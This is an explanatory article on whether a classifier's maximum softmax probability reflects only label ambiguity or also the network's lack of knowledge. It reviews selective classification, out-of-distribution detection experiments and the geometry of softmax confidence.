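# Softmax response as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty, and whether ambiguous or out-of-distribution inputs cause classifier errors

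## What the softmax response is and what the two questions are

The softmax response is the largest class probability that a neural network classifier gives for an input. A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as images of handwritten digits into the classes 0 to 9. It outputs a probability for every class and predicts the most probable one. Engineers commonly treat the softmax response as the classifier's confidence and use it to decide which predictions to trust.

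Researchers disagree about what the softmax response measures. Many hold that it reflects only the ambiguity of the input, not gaps in what the network has learned. They also disagree about why classifiers make mistakes. The labels may be ambiguous, the inputs may be unlike the training data, or the network may fail on clear and ordinary inputs.

### From logits to one number

A network's last layer produces one raw score per class, the logit. Logits can have any size and either sign, so they are not yet probabilities. The softmax function converts them: it takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. With n classes and logits z₁ to zₙ, the probability of class i is

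pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

Suppose a network is given a photograph and produces logits of 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.1 for horse. The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, which sum to about 11.21. Dividing each by that total gives probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The prediction is "cat" and the softmax response is 0.66. Many papers call this quantity the maximum softmax probability.

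Softmax entropy is a related measure that uses the probabilities of all classes, not just the highest one. It is the sum of −p log p over all classes, so it is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally probable. For the cat photograph it is 0.85 (using natural logarithms), and the maximum for three classes is 1.10. A low softmax response or a high softmax entropy indicates uncertainty.

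The softmax response depends only on the differences between logits, which the exponential stretches. Doubling the three logits to 4.0, 2.0 and 0.2 raises the softmax response from 0.66 to 0.86 without changing the order of the classes. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) gave this stretching as one reason networks often assign high probabilities to inputs that do not merit them. When they fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, the softmax response averaged 91%. So a softmax response of 0.9 does not necessarily mean a 90% chance of being right.

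### Declining to answer

The main practical use of the softmax response is selective classification, in which the system may withhold a prediction. The system gives its prediction if the response reaches a chosen threshold and otherwise passes the case to a person or a slower procedure. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, gives the example of a diagnostic model that cannot determine whether a tumour is benign and flags the scan for a radiologist.

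In 1957, C. K. Chow set out a theory of when a recognition system should refuse to answer. He developed it in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which relates the share of cases a system rejects to its error rate. The optimal policy, now known as Chow's rule, compares the expected penalties of answering and refusing. Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and a refusal carries a smaller penalty c. The expected penalty for answering with the most likely class is then 1 minus the probability of that class. Refusing has the lower penalty when the largest class probability is below 1 − c, which is how *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) states the rule. If c is 0.3, the threshold is 0.7, and a system that treated the cat photograph's 0.66 as a true probability would refuse to answer.

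Chow's rule is optimal when it uses the true probabilities. A softmax output is a network's estimate of them, and the estimate can be bad. Much of the later argument about the softmax response is about how it behaves when the estimate differs from the true probabilities.

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the softmax response as a simple baseline for detecting both a deep network's wrong predictions and inputs from a different source than its training data. They evaluated it by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a score ranks a random member of one group above a random member of another. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

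Hendrycks and Gimpel found that the softmax response separated correct predictions from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.97 on MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.93 on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and 0.87 on CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in a hundred classes). It separated digits from printed letters with an AUROC of 0.85. Wrong predictions on CIFAR-10 still had an average softmax response of 80%, so the score's absolute value could be misleading even though it was useful for ranking predictions. A variant close to entropy gave similar results.

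Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, named the softmax response and used it to limit a classifier's error rate with high probability. They measured a selective classifier by its coverage, the share of inputs it answers, and its selective risk, the error rate on those answers. Their CIFAR-10 network classified about 93.5% of images correctly. They used roughly 5,000 images to choose a threshold meant to keep selective risk at or below 1% with 99.9% probability, then tested it on another 5,000. The system answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong.

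They also wrote that they knew of no rigorous explanation for why the score works. Selective classification does not need one, because it only requires that wrong predictions tend to score lower than right ones. So people can agree that the softmax response is useful and still disagree about what it measures.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

The disagreement is usually described in terms of two kinds of uncertainty, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) illustrate with a pair of examples in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. Uncertainty about whether a coin will land heads or tails is aleatoric, from the Latin for dice, and studying the coin longer will not reduce it much. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but that uncertainty is epistemic. It comes from a lack of knowledge, and a dictionary would remove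 it.

Although the examples are clear, the literature doesn't define aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty clearly. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) shows that each term has come to cover several distinct mathematical quantities. A blog post, *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, describes a conflict that is especially relevant here, about errors that arise because the model is too simple for the task.

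If inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the correct label is "yes" exactly when the number lies between 3 and 7, then the label is not random. But a linear classifier can place only one cut-off on the number line, so its lowest possible error rate is 30%. For example, it can predict "yes" for every number above 3, which is wrong from 7 upwards. This raises the question of what kind of uncertainty the 30% represents.

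Some authors define aleatoric uncertainty as the risk that remains for the best model in a given class, even with unlimited data, which makes the whole 30% aleatoric. This fits the common description of aleatoric uncertainty as "irreducible" and the principle that epistemic uncertainty should vanish with unlimited data. Others define aleatoric uncertainty as the spread of the true label at each input, which makes it zero here because anyone who knew the rule would never be wrong. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use this second definition because choosing a stronger model can also reduce uncertainty. *DEUP* (2021), a paper on predicting epistemic uncertainty directly, and the lecture notes by Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, use it too.

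From here on, aleatoric uncertainty means the uncertainty about the label that remains when the true label probabilities for the input are known. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that comes from the model's lack of knowledge and that more or better data could remove. The linear classifier's 30% fits the second definition a little awkwardly, since more data of the same sort would not change it. Such cases are not aleatoric, and *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) calls them "systematic epistemic uncertainty".

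Because aleatoric uncertainty is defined here as the spread of the true label, the claim that it causes classifier errors can turn out false. If the definition also covered the failings of a weak model, the claim would be partly true by definition, and a badly designed network's mistakes could be counted as noise in the data.

It also lets us divide an error rate into two parts. If an input has a true probability of 0.6 of being a cat and 0.4 of being a dog, even the best possible classifier will be wrong on 40% of such inputs. The Bayes error is this unavoidable error rate averaged over all inputs. The excess error is a real classifier's error rate minus the Bayes error. In the number-line example, the Bayes error is zero and the excess error is 30%.

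The true label probabilities, and therefore the aleatoric uncertainty, depend on what information the input contains about the object. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example in which two classes overlap when the data contain one measurement but separate completely when a second is added. Similarly, a photograph shrunk to a few dozen pixels may be truly ambiguous even though the original was not.

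### Five kinds of difficult input

A classifier can be wrong, or unsure, about inputs that have little in common with one another.

| Kind of input | Example | Is the correct label clear? | Does it resemble the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | A handwritten mark halfway between a 4 and a 9 | No | It may |
| Mislabelled | A plain 7 that the dataset records as a 1 | Yes, but the record is wrong | Yes |
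| Clear but hard for the model | An ordinary, legible 5 that the network reads as a 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Out-of-distribution, new class | A letter B shown to a digit classifier | No class on the list is correct | No |
| Out-of-distribution, known class in an unfamiliar appearance | A drawing of a dog shown to a network trained on photographs | Yes | No |

Ambiguity in this sense is a property of the input and does not depend on any network's output. Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022) stress this in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, because it is easy to call an image ambiguous just because a network is uncertain about it. They ran a standard digit classifier on the 10,000 MNIST test images and inspected by eye the 300 with the highest softmax entropy. Only 18 seemed possibly ambiguous to them. Some of the other 282 were not valid digits, and others were clear digits for which the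 network gave no single class a clearly higher score. This was one classifier on an easy dataset, and they call their selection subjective, but the result is still a good reason not to define ambiguity by the network's uncertainty.

Mislabelled inputs are often grouped with ambiguous ones. Valdenegro-Toro, for example, lists wrong labels and disagreement between annotators together as data uncertainty. The two problems need different remedies, because a careful second look corrects a wrong label but doesn't make a truly ambiguous image any clearer. A mislabelled test image can also cause a correct prediction to be counted as an error.

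Research on selective classification divides the cases differently. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. As Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues explain it, ambiguity covers overlapping classes and labelling errors, and novelty covers shifted data and rare inputs. A legible, ordinary 5 that the network gets wrong doesn't clearly fit either category. It does fit the account in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025), which treats label noise, the limits of the model class and data shift as separate reasons why selective classifiers fall short of the ideal.

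"Out-of-distribution" covers two different situations. An input may belong to none of the classes the network knows, so a digit classifier shown the letter B can only give a wrong answer. An input may also belong to a known class but look unlike the training images, as the drawing of a dog does, and the network may well classify it correctly. Weiss and colleagues describe a medical example of the second situation, in which an ultrasound image shows an implant. Few training images contained one, so the network may mistake it for a sign of cancer, though a human expert would not. A result about new classes may therefore not hold for familiar classes that look different.

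An input can be both ambiguous and out-of-distribution. For example, a photo of a road in snow at dusk may be hard for anyone to make out and also unlike the training data.

### What the score measures, and what causes the errors

The measurement question is whether only an ambiguous label can make the softmax response low, or whether the network's lack of knowledge can too. If the softmax response measured only aleatoric uncertainty, it would be low for the mark that could be a 4 or a 9. It would stay high for the drawing of the dog, however unfamiliar the drawing was to the network, because the correct label is clear.

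The question about causes is how many of a classifier's errors occur on ambiguous inputs, how many on mislabelled ones, how many on out-of-distribution ones, and how many on clear, familiar ones. The answer can differ between datasets and between weak and strong networks.

Knowing what the softmax response measures does not tell us what causes a classifier's errors. Even if the score measures ambiguity and low scores pick out errors, the errors may have another cause. Bickford Smith and colleagues count a mistaken link between a model's uncertainty and its accuracy among the field's confusions. If the softmax response tracked only label ambiguity, a poorly trained network would still make many mistakes on a test set of unambiguous digits, and ambiguity would explain none of them. If the score instead mixed aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, a very good network could still make nearly all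 its remaining mistakes on ambiguous images.

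## The case that softmax response measures only aleatoric uncertainty

The argument for this view is that training pushes a network's output towards the true label probabilities, so a well-trained network gives a low softmax response when the label is ambiguous. A single network also gives only one set of probabilities, which cannot show how much the predictions of other networks that fit the training data equally well would differ from its own.

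### What training pushes the output towards

Engineers train most classifiers by minimising a penalty called cross-entropy. For each training image, the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the recorded label. The penalty is 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and 2.30 when it is 0.1.

Suppose an input has true label probabilities π₁ to πₙ and the network outputs p₁ to pₙ. The average penalty over the labels the input could receive is

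−Σ πᵢ log pᵢ = −Σ πᵢ log πᵢ + Σ πᵢ log(πᵢ / pᵢ)

The term −Σ πᵢ log πᵢ is the entropy of the true label probabilities, which the network cannot change. The other term on the right is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the output equals these probabilities and positive otherwise. So the expected penalty is lowest when the network outputs the true label probabilities.

At that optimum, the softmax response is the true probability of the most likely label, so one minus the softmax response is the Bayes error at that input.

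Suppose 70% of labellers call an image a "1" and 30% call it a "7", and these shares are the true label probabilities. The expected cross-entropy loss is lowest when the network gives "1" a probability of 0.7, so that is the optimal softmax response. The loss is 0.61 there, compared with 0.69 at 0.5, 0.76 at 0.9 and 1.39 at 0.99. The Bayes error for such images is 30%.

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, rely on this property of cross-entropy when they use softmax entropy as their measure of aleatoric uncertainty. The derivation makes four assumptions:

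- There is enough training data near the input. A dataset usually contains an image once, with one label, so the network has to estimate the 70/30 split from similar images. If it memorises the single label instead, the penalty on that image is lowest at a probability of 1.0.
- The network has enough capacity. The linear classifier in the number-line example could not output the right probabilities everywhere, however much data it had.
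- Training succeeds in finding something close to the minimum.
- The training labels come from the same label distribution. If the makers of a dataset record only the majority vote, every image like this one has the label "1", and the optimal output is 1.0 even though 30% of labellers disagree.

A network that met all four conditions would have no epistemic uncertainty. So the derivation shows that softmax response measures only aleatoric uncertainty in a perfect network, but not that an imperfect network's score excludes epistemic uncertainty.

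It also doesn't cover inputs that never occur in training, because they contribute nothing to the average penalty. Mukhoti and colleagues accept this. They hold that aleatoric uncertainty is only meaningful for inputs that the training distribution could produce, and that softmax entropy for other inputs may be high, low or anything in between. They therefore claim only that the score is unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, not that it stays confident on every unfamiliar input with a clear label.

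### What a single network cannot show

Many different networks can fit the same training data. Where they disagree about a new input, the data has not settled the answer, and that is epistemic uncertainty. A common way to estimate it is to train an ensemble, which is several networks that start from different random weights, and to average their outputs. The uncertainty of the average then splits exactly into two parts:

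entropy of the average output = average entropy of the members' outputs + mutual information

The mutual information measures how much the members disagree, and it is zero when they all give the same probabilities. Researchers usually interpret the average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information as epistemic uncertainty.

Two ensembles can have the same average output for very different reasons. Suppose both average 0.5 for "1" and 0.5 for "7":

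| | All members output 0.5/0.5 | Half output 1/0, half output 0/1 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the average output | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Average entropy of the members | 0.69 | 0 |
| Mutual information | 0 | 0.69 |
| Softmax response of any one member | 0.5 | 1.0 |

If every ensemble member outputs 0.5/0.5, any one of them is enough to show that the image is ambiguous. If some output 1/0 and others output 0/1, the uncertainty is entirely epistemic, and a single member would not reveal it because its softmax response would be 1.0.

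Mukhoti and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose an ensemble's average output has about the same entropy on two inputs, but its mutual information is clearly higher on one of them. The average entropy of its members must then be lower on that input, so some members must have lower softmax entropy on it than on the other input. Their softmax entropy therefore puts the two inputs in the wrong order for epistemic uncertainty.

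In an earlier version of the paper, *Deterministic Neural Networks with Appropriate Inductive Biases Capture Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) concluded that softmax entropy cannot capture epistemic uncertainty "because deep ensembles can". In the later version, they make the weaker claim that softmax entropy "might not" capture it, and add that some architectures may behave differently.

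The more careful wording is closer to what the proof supports, because the proof only compares inputs with similar total entropy. Suppose clear, familiar images have a total entropy of 0.05, and unfamiliar ones have a total of 0.60, split equally between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. A typical single network would then have an entropy of about 0.30 on the unfamiliar images, well above its entropy on the familiar ones. The decomposition allows both kinds of uncertainty to rise together across real images, so a single network's score may still carry information about epistemic uncertainty, although it carries no guarantee.

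Mukhoti and colleagues also trained five networks on points along a line, with both labels occurring near −4 and 4 and no training data between −2 and 2. All five had high softmax entropy in the ambiguous regions, but in the empty region their entropies ranged from low to high. They then trained 30 networks on CIFAR-10 and ran them on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers that belong to none of the CIFAR-10 classes. The distribution of softmax entropy on the house numbers varied considerably between networks, although the training data was the same. Softmax entropy on unfamiliar images therefore depends partly on random differences between training runs.

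### Why the score can stay high on unfamiliar inputs

One reason is geometric. Many networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that multiplying almost any input to such a network by a large enough number brings its softmax response as close to 1 as one likes.

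The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, within each of which every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. As the multiplier grows, the input moves outwards in a straight line. The regions are convex, so the input cannot return to a region it has left, and since there are finitely many regions, it must eventually stay in one. From there each logit changes at its own constant rate, and the gap between the largest logit and the others grows without limit.

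For example, suppose two logits in the final region are 0.2 and 0.1 times the multiplier. Raising the multiplier from 10 to 50 increases the gap from 1 to 5 and the softmax response from 0.73 to 0.993. This requires only that no two classes' logits differ by just a constant throughout that region, a condition Hein and colleagues think ordinary training would almost always satisfy. Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all the logits by a constant, does not help because the gap still grows without limit.

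Hein and colleagues say that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so they tested the idea on trained networks. They multiplied the pixel values of random noise images until the softmax response reached 99.9%. The median multiplier was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. They then moved the pixel values back into the valid range, and on each of their four datasets more than 98% of the resulting images still had a softmax response above 95%.

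These are artificial images, and the same networks did better on real ones. The CIFAR-10 network had an average softmax response of 0.95 on its own test images, 0.80 on house numbers and 0.76 on CIFAR-100 photographs. The last two values are lower than the first, but still much too high for images that belong to none of the network's classes. The score separated house numbers from CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.85. So the theorem explains how the score can fail badly, but it doesn't describe what usually happens with natural photographs.

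Hein and colleagues also showed that the softmax function alone does not cause high responses far from the training data. Radial basis function networks, which compute their logits from distances to the training points, give nearly equal probabilities to all classes there. They also trained a ReLU network to give equal probabilities on altered noise images, which lowered its average softmax response on house numbers from 0.80 to 0.26 with no loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its average response on CIFAR-100 photographs stayed at 0.76. Training can therefore make the softmax response react to some kinds of unfamiliar input, although the effect may not carry over to images that look more like the training images.

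Ulmer and Cinà's *Know Your Limits* extended the proof to cases where only one feature of the input grows, such as a single measurement in a patient's record. It also showed that, under mild conditions, the entropy and mutual information of a ReLU ensemble settle at fixed values far from the data, though those values need not be low. The behaviour of ReLU networks at extreme distances is therefore a weak reason for singling out the softmax response, because mutual information, the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty, also stops responding there.

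The other main reason is feature collapse. A classifier's earlier layers turn an image into a list of numbers, its features, and the last layer computes the logits from them. The earlier layers only need to keep information that helps distinguish the training classes, so they may discard whatever makes an unfamiliar image unusual and give it the same features as an ordinary training image. The two images then have the same logits and softmax response, and no calculation on those features can distinguish the images.

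van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, illustrate this with two clusters of points on a plane, one for each class. An unconstrained network squeezed the whole plane almost onto a single line. A point that had been far from both clusters ended up on top of one of them.

The remedy they use is to make the features roughly preserve distances. For any two inputs, the distance between their features must lie between a lower and an upper multiple of the distance between the inputs themselves:

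K₁ · d(x₁, x₂) ≤ d(f(x₁), f(x₂)) ≤ K₂ · d(x₁, x₂)

The lower limit stops different inputs from collapsing together, and the upper limit stops small changes in the input from having huge effects. Van Amersfoort and colleagues approximate these limits with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and spectral normalisation, which limits how much a layer can stretch distances.

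They tested the remedy on two models that replace the softmax layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical method whose uncertainty increases with distance from the training data. Without the constraint, one model separated CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.50, which is chance, and the other with 0.88. With the constraint, both reached 0.96. The constrained models also used a different and slightly more accurate architecture, so the constraint may not explain the whole improvement. Neither model used the softmax response, so the result is only indirect evidence about it. But it shows that a network can classify with 94% accuracy while its features lose the information needed to recognise unfamiliar images.

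The softmax function also discards the overall size of the logits, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change its output. Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, argue that this overall size reveals how familiar an input is. In their example, two CIFAR-100 images had softmax responses of 1.0 and 0.998, but the network classified one correctly and ranked the true class of the other 27th. The negative energy, a score based on the overall size of the logits, was 32.5 for the correctly classified image and 14.1 for the other.

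Two selected images can only illustrate the point, and a larger comparison by Mukhoti and colleagues found little difference between the energy score and softmax entropy. The energy score separated CIFAR-10 images from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.946, against 0.944 for softmax entropy. It was slightly worse at separating them from CIFAR-100 images, with 0.889 against 0.894. Most of the information those networks lost about unfamiliar images was probably lost before the softmax step.

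### Measuring unfamiliarity separately

If softmax entropy covers only ambiguity, unfamiliarity needs a separate score. For their method, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, Mukhoti and colleagues train a softmax classifier with residual connections and spectral normalisation, then fit a multivariate Gaussian to the training features of each class. They use these Gaussians to estimate how dense the training data is around a new image's features, and this density is the score.

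A low density means the image is unfamiliar and its softmax output cannot be trusted. If the density is high, softmax entropy shows whether the image is clear or ambiguous. Both steps use a single network, so there is no need to train an ensemble.

To test the separation, Mukhoti and colleagues made ambiguous but familiar images with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds an image from the code. They blended the codes of two MNIST digits to get images with features of both. They then combined 60,000 of these images with the 60,000 standard training digits to make Dirty-MNIST. For unfamiliar data, they used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

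Softmax entropy was low for the standard digits and high for the most ambiguous ones, as the aleatoric reading predicts. But the values for clothing overlapped heavily with those for ambiguous digits, so a high entropy could mean either. The table compares softmax entropy with feature density on this test and on several standard ones, in which the unfamiliar images come from a different dataset:

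| Training data | Unfamiliar images | AUROC, softmax entropy | AUROC, feature density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 0.830 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.944 | 0.979 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.894 | 0.913 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | 0.884 | 0.911 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.774 | 0.875 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | 0.815 | 0.831 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-O | 0.514 | 0.713 |

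Feature density did better than softmax entropy in every row, but by only two to four points on CIFAR-10. A score with no epistemic content should have been near 0.5 throughout, unless the unfamiliar images also looked ambiguous. Softmax entropy was near 0.5 only on ImageNet-O, whose makers chose its images because a standard network was wrongly confident about them. These figures are consistent with the view of Pearce and colleagues that the softmax output carries some epistemic information.

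Mukhoti and colleagues attribute the good results on standard benchmarks to the benchmarks' lack of ambiguous images. If nearly all the familiar images are clear, any image with high entropy is probably unfamiliar. This explains why ambiguity doesn't interfere with detecting unfamiliar images on CIFAR-10, but not why a purely aleatoric score would rise on images of house numbers.

How well density worked also depended heavily on the network. On Dirty-MNIST, density had an AUROC of only 0.71 with LeNet, a small older architecture without the distance-preserving features, compared with 0.84 for softmax entropy. Replacing the softmax score with a density score doesn't help if the features have collapsed.

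A more practical test used active learning, in which a network starts with a few labelled images and is repeatedly given labels for the unlabelled images it is most uncertain about. Labels for ambiguous images are largely wasted, because no amount of data makes those images clear. Mukhoti and colleagues started with 20 labelled digits and added five at a time, up to 300.

When all the available images were standard MNIST digits, choosing which images to label by softmax entropy took 245 labels to reach 90% accuracy. Choosing by feature density took 160, and choosing by the mutual information of a three-member ensemble took 155. When the pool instead contained 1,000 standard digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones, accuracy reached 70% at 240 labels with feature density but peaked at about 50% with softmax entropy.

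The second result strongly suggests that softmax entropy favored ambiguous images over informative ones. It shows that ambiguity can outweigh anything else that affects the score. But there were 60 ambiguous digits for every standard one, so even a score that mixed both kinds of uncertainty could have failed in this way.

Another experiment was based on the idea that more data should reduce epistemic uncertainty but not change aleatoric uncertainty. Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks on 10%, 20% and 100% of CIFAR-10. The average mutual information of an ensemble fell from 0.46 to 0.22 to 0.05, while the average softmax entropy of a single network went from 0.32 to 0.23 to 0.27.

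This fits the aleatoric reading, since the score barely changed when epistemic uncertainty dropped sharply. But it doesn't show that the score measured ambiguity correctly. A network trained on 5,000 images makes many more mistakes than one trained on 50,000, so similar average entropy may also mean that the first network was overconfident. The average can also stay stable when the scores for individual images have large errors in opposite directions.

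### Testing detectors on ambiguous images

To build Dirty-MNIST, Mukhoti and colleagues used the mutual information of an ensemble to remove meaningless images, and softmax entropy to balance the levels of ambiguity. Weiss and colleagues point out that this makes the dataset circular as a general test of uncertainty scores, because the ambiguous images may be unusually easy to detect with scores similar to those used to select them. They also found that 37% of the supposedly ambiguous images had unambiguous labels.

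This criticism weakens the finding that softmax entropy identifies the ambiguous digits in Dirty-MNIST. It matters less for the comparison with clothing images, because those were not filtered by an uncertainty score.

After checking MNIST by hand and finding few ambiguous images, Weiss and colleagues built AmbiGuess, a method that creates such images without using an uncertainty score. They trained a separate autoencoder for each pair of classes, such as 0 and 7. They forced the codes of the two classes into separate clusters and turned codes from the gap between the clusters into images. The system's discriminator estimated the probability that each image belonged to each of the two classes. They kept a test image only if the two probabilities differed by no more than 0.25.

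This gave them 20,000 training images and 10,000 test images for each of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. As a check, they trained classifiers on a mixture of standard and ambiguous images. On the ambiguous MNIST test images, the most probable class matched the label only 53% of the time, but one of the two most probable classes did so 98% of the time. In 95% of cases, the two most probable classes were the intended pair.

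Weiss and colleagues looked through 300 images from each set and found some that most people would consider clear. Many of the ambiguous clothing images are overlays that would never occur in reality, such as a shoe on top of a bag. No panel of people labelled the images, so the evidence for their ambiguity comes from how they were made, how classifiers responded to them and the researchers' own inspection.

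Weiss and colleagues then compared 16 detectors, which score inputs to flag those a classifier may get wrong. Four used the softmax output of one network, including the softmax response and softmax entropy. Seven combined the outputs of an ensemble or of repeated runs with parts of the network randomly switched off. Another, Dissector, compared predictions from different layers. Three were "surprise" measures, which check how unusual the network's internal activity is compared with its activity on the training data. The last was an autoencoder, which flags images it cannot rebuild accurately.

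The detectors had to separate standard test images from four kinds of difficult input: ambiguous images, corrupted images (with noise or blur, for example), invalid images and adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to cause a mistake. The invalid images were clothing for the digit classifiers and digits for the clothing classifiers. Because the training data included ambiguous images, the ambiguous test images were familiar to the networks. The table gives average AUROCs over four architectures for five of the detectors, with the digit classifiers first and the clothing classifiers second:

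| Detector | Ambiguous | Corrupted | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 0.96 / 0.91 | 0.78 / 0.71 | 0.79 / 0.73 |
| Softmax entropy | 0.97 / 0.92 | 0.78 / 0.72 | 0.79 / 0.74 |
| Ensemble mutual information | 0.84 / 0.57 | 0.84 / 0.76 | 0.88 / 0.70 |
| Surprise, by Mahalanobis distance | 0.31 / 0.32 | 0.87 / 0.83 | 0.98 / 0.95 |
| Autoencoder | 0.62 / 0.53 | 0.84 / 0.77 | 1.00 / 0.49 |

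The softmax scores were excellent at finding ambiguous images and much weaker on the other kinds. The surprise measure was much better on the other kinds than on ambiguous images, where its AUROC of about 0.3 means it usually rated them less surprising than standard ones. The autoencoder found clothing among digits perfectly but did no better than chance at finding digits among clothing, probably because a network that can rebuild complicated images can also rebuild simple ones.

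This is better evidence than Dirty-MNIST that the softmax response tracks ambiguity, because the images were not selected using an uncertainty score. The ensemble result also shows that mutual information does not always measure only epistemic uncertainty. Mutual information separated ambiguous digits from standard ones with an AUROC of 0.84, even though the ambiguous digits were familiar and the ensemble members should have disagreed little about them.

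However, the results do not support the word "only". The softmax response had AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.79 on corrupted and invalid images, well above chance. The corrupted images are a doubtful test, because noise or blur can remove the details that made a label clear, so a lower score may reflect real ambiguity. The result for invalid images is harder to explain this way, because a picture of a shirt is not ambiguous between a 4 and a 9, yet it tended to get a lower softmax response than an ordinary digit.

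## The case that softmax response mixes both kinds of uncertainty

Softmax response tends to be lower for out-of-distribution images, such as a picture of a shirt given to a digit classifier. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, point out that a score with no information about epistemic uncertainty should detect such images only at chance, with an AUROC of 0.5. On the benchmarks they surveyed, softmax confidence (either softmax response or softmax entropy) reached 0.75 to 0.99. Methods designed to capture epistemic uncertainty typically added only 0.01 to 0.05.

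Their explanation is that ordinary training, though not designed to do so, gives a network two properties that tend to lower its confidence on unfamiliar images. These are the arrangement of the classes in the last layer and the kind of features the earlier layers extract.

### How an unfamiliar image can lower the score

The last layer has a weight vector for each class. It computes a class's logit by multiplying that vector with the image's feature vector z, so the logit depends on the lengths of the two vectors and the angle θ between them. Leaving out the small constant that networks usually add to each logit, the softmax probabilities are

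pᵢ = exp(‖wᵢ‖ ‖z‖ cos θᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(‖wⱼ‖ ‖z‖ cos θⱼ)

The feature length ‖z‖ multiplies every logit, so it acts like an inverse temperature. Halving it halves every logit, which moves the probabilities closer together.

Suppose a network has three classes whose weight vectors have length 1 and lie 120° apart. The formula then gives these values:

| Image | Feature length | Angle to nearest class | Logits | Softmax response |
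|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical training image | 4 | 0° | 4, −2, −2 | 0.995 |
| Unfamiliar, with weak features | 1 | 0° | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.69 |
| Unfamiliar, with an odd mix of features | 4 | 50° | 2.6, 1.4, −3.9 | 0.77 |
| Ambiguous between two classes | 4 | 60° | 2, 2, −4 | 0.50 |

The last three images all get a low score, but only one of them is ambiguous.

Softmax response flags an unfamiliar image only if the image's features lie close enough to a boundary between classes. If the threshold is set so that 95% of training images pass, the features must lie closer to a boundary than those of 95% of the training images. For a density score to flag the image, its features only need to lie outside the clusters that the training images form.

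The size of the low-confidence region depends partly on how the weight vectors are arranged. Pearce and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, cross-entropy training with a limit on feature size favours weight vectors of equal length, spread as far apart as possible. For K classes, the cosine of the angle between any two is then −1/(K − 1), so the angle is 120° for three classes and about 96° for ten. They found roughly this pattern in several trained networks, although the vectors of related classes, such as dog breeds, were somewhat closer together.

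Evenly spaced weight vectors produce a larger low-confidence region than less evenly spaced ones. Pearce and colleagues also prove, for two and three classes and approximately for large numbers of classes, that with even spacing the softmax response falls as the features turn away from the nearest weight vector. With uneven spacing, the response may not fall as the features turn away.

To test whether spacing matters in practice, they trained a small network on three of the MNIST digits and used Fashion-MNIST clothing as the unfamiliar data. They trained several versions with the last layer's weight vectors frozen in different arrangements, and one with all weights trainable. Every version classified about 99.5% of the test digits correctly, but only the evenly spaced version and the fully trainable one detected the clothing well.

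The experiment is good evidence that spacing has a causal effect, because it changed the spacing and left accuracy almost unchanged. It also shows that two almost equally accurate classifiers can differ greatly in their softmax response to unfamiliar images. However, it used only three classes and one unfamiliar dataset.

Spacing alone isn't enough, because an unfamiliar image's feature vector could still be long and point straight at a class. Pearce and colleagues argue that deep networks make this less likely by acting as filters. Training favours features that distinguish the classes, such as the strokes of particular digits. An unfamiliar image usually contains few of these features, which shortens its feature vector, or combines them in ways no training image did, which changes the vector's direction. In their trained networks, unfamiliar images tended to have shorter feature vectors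 and larger angles to the nearest class.

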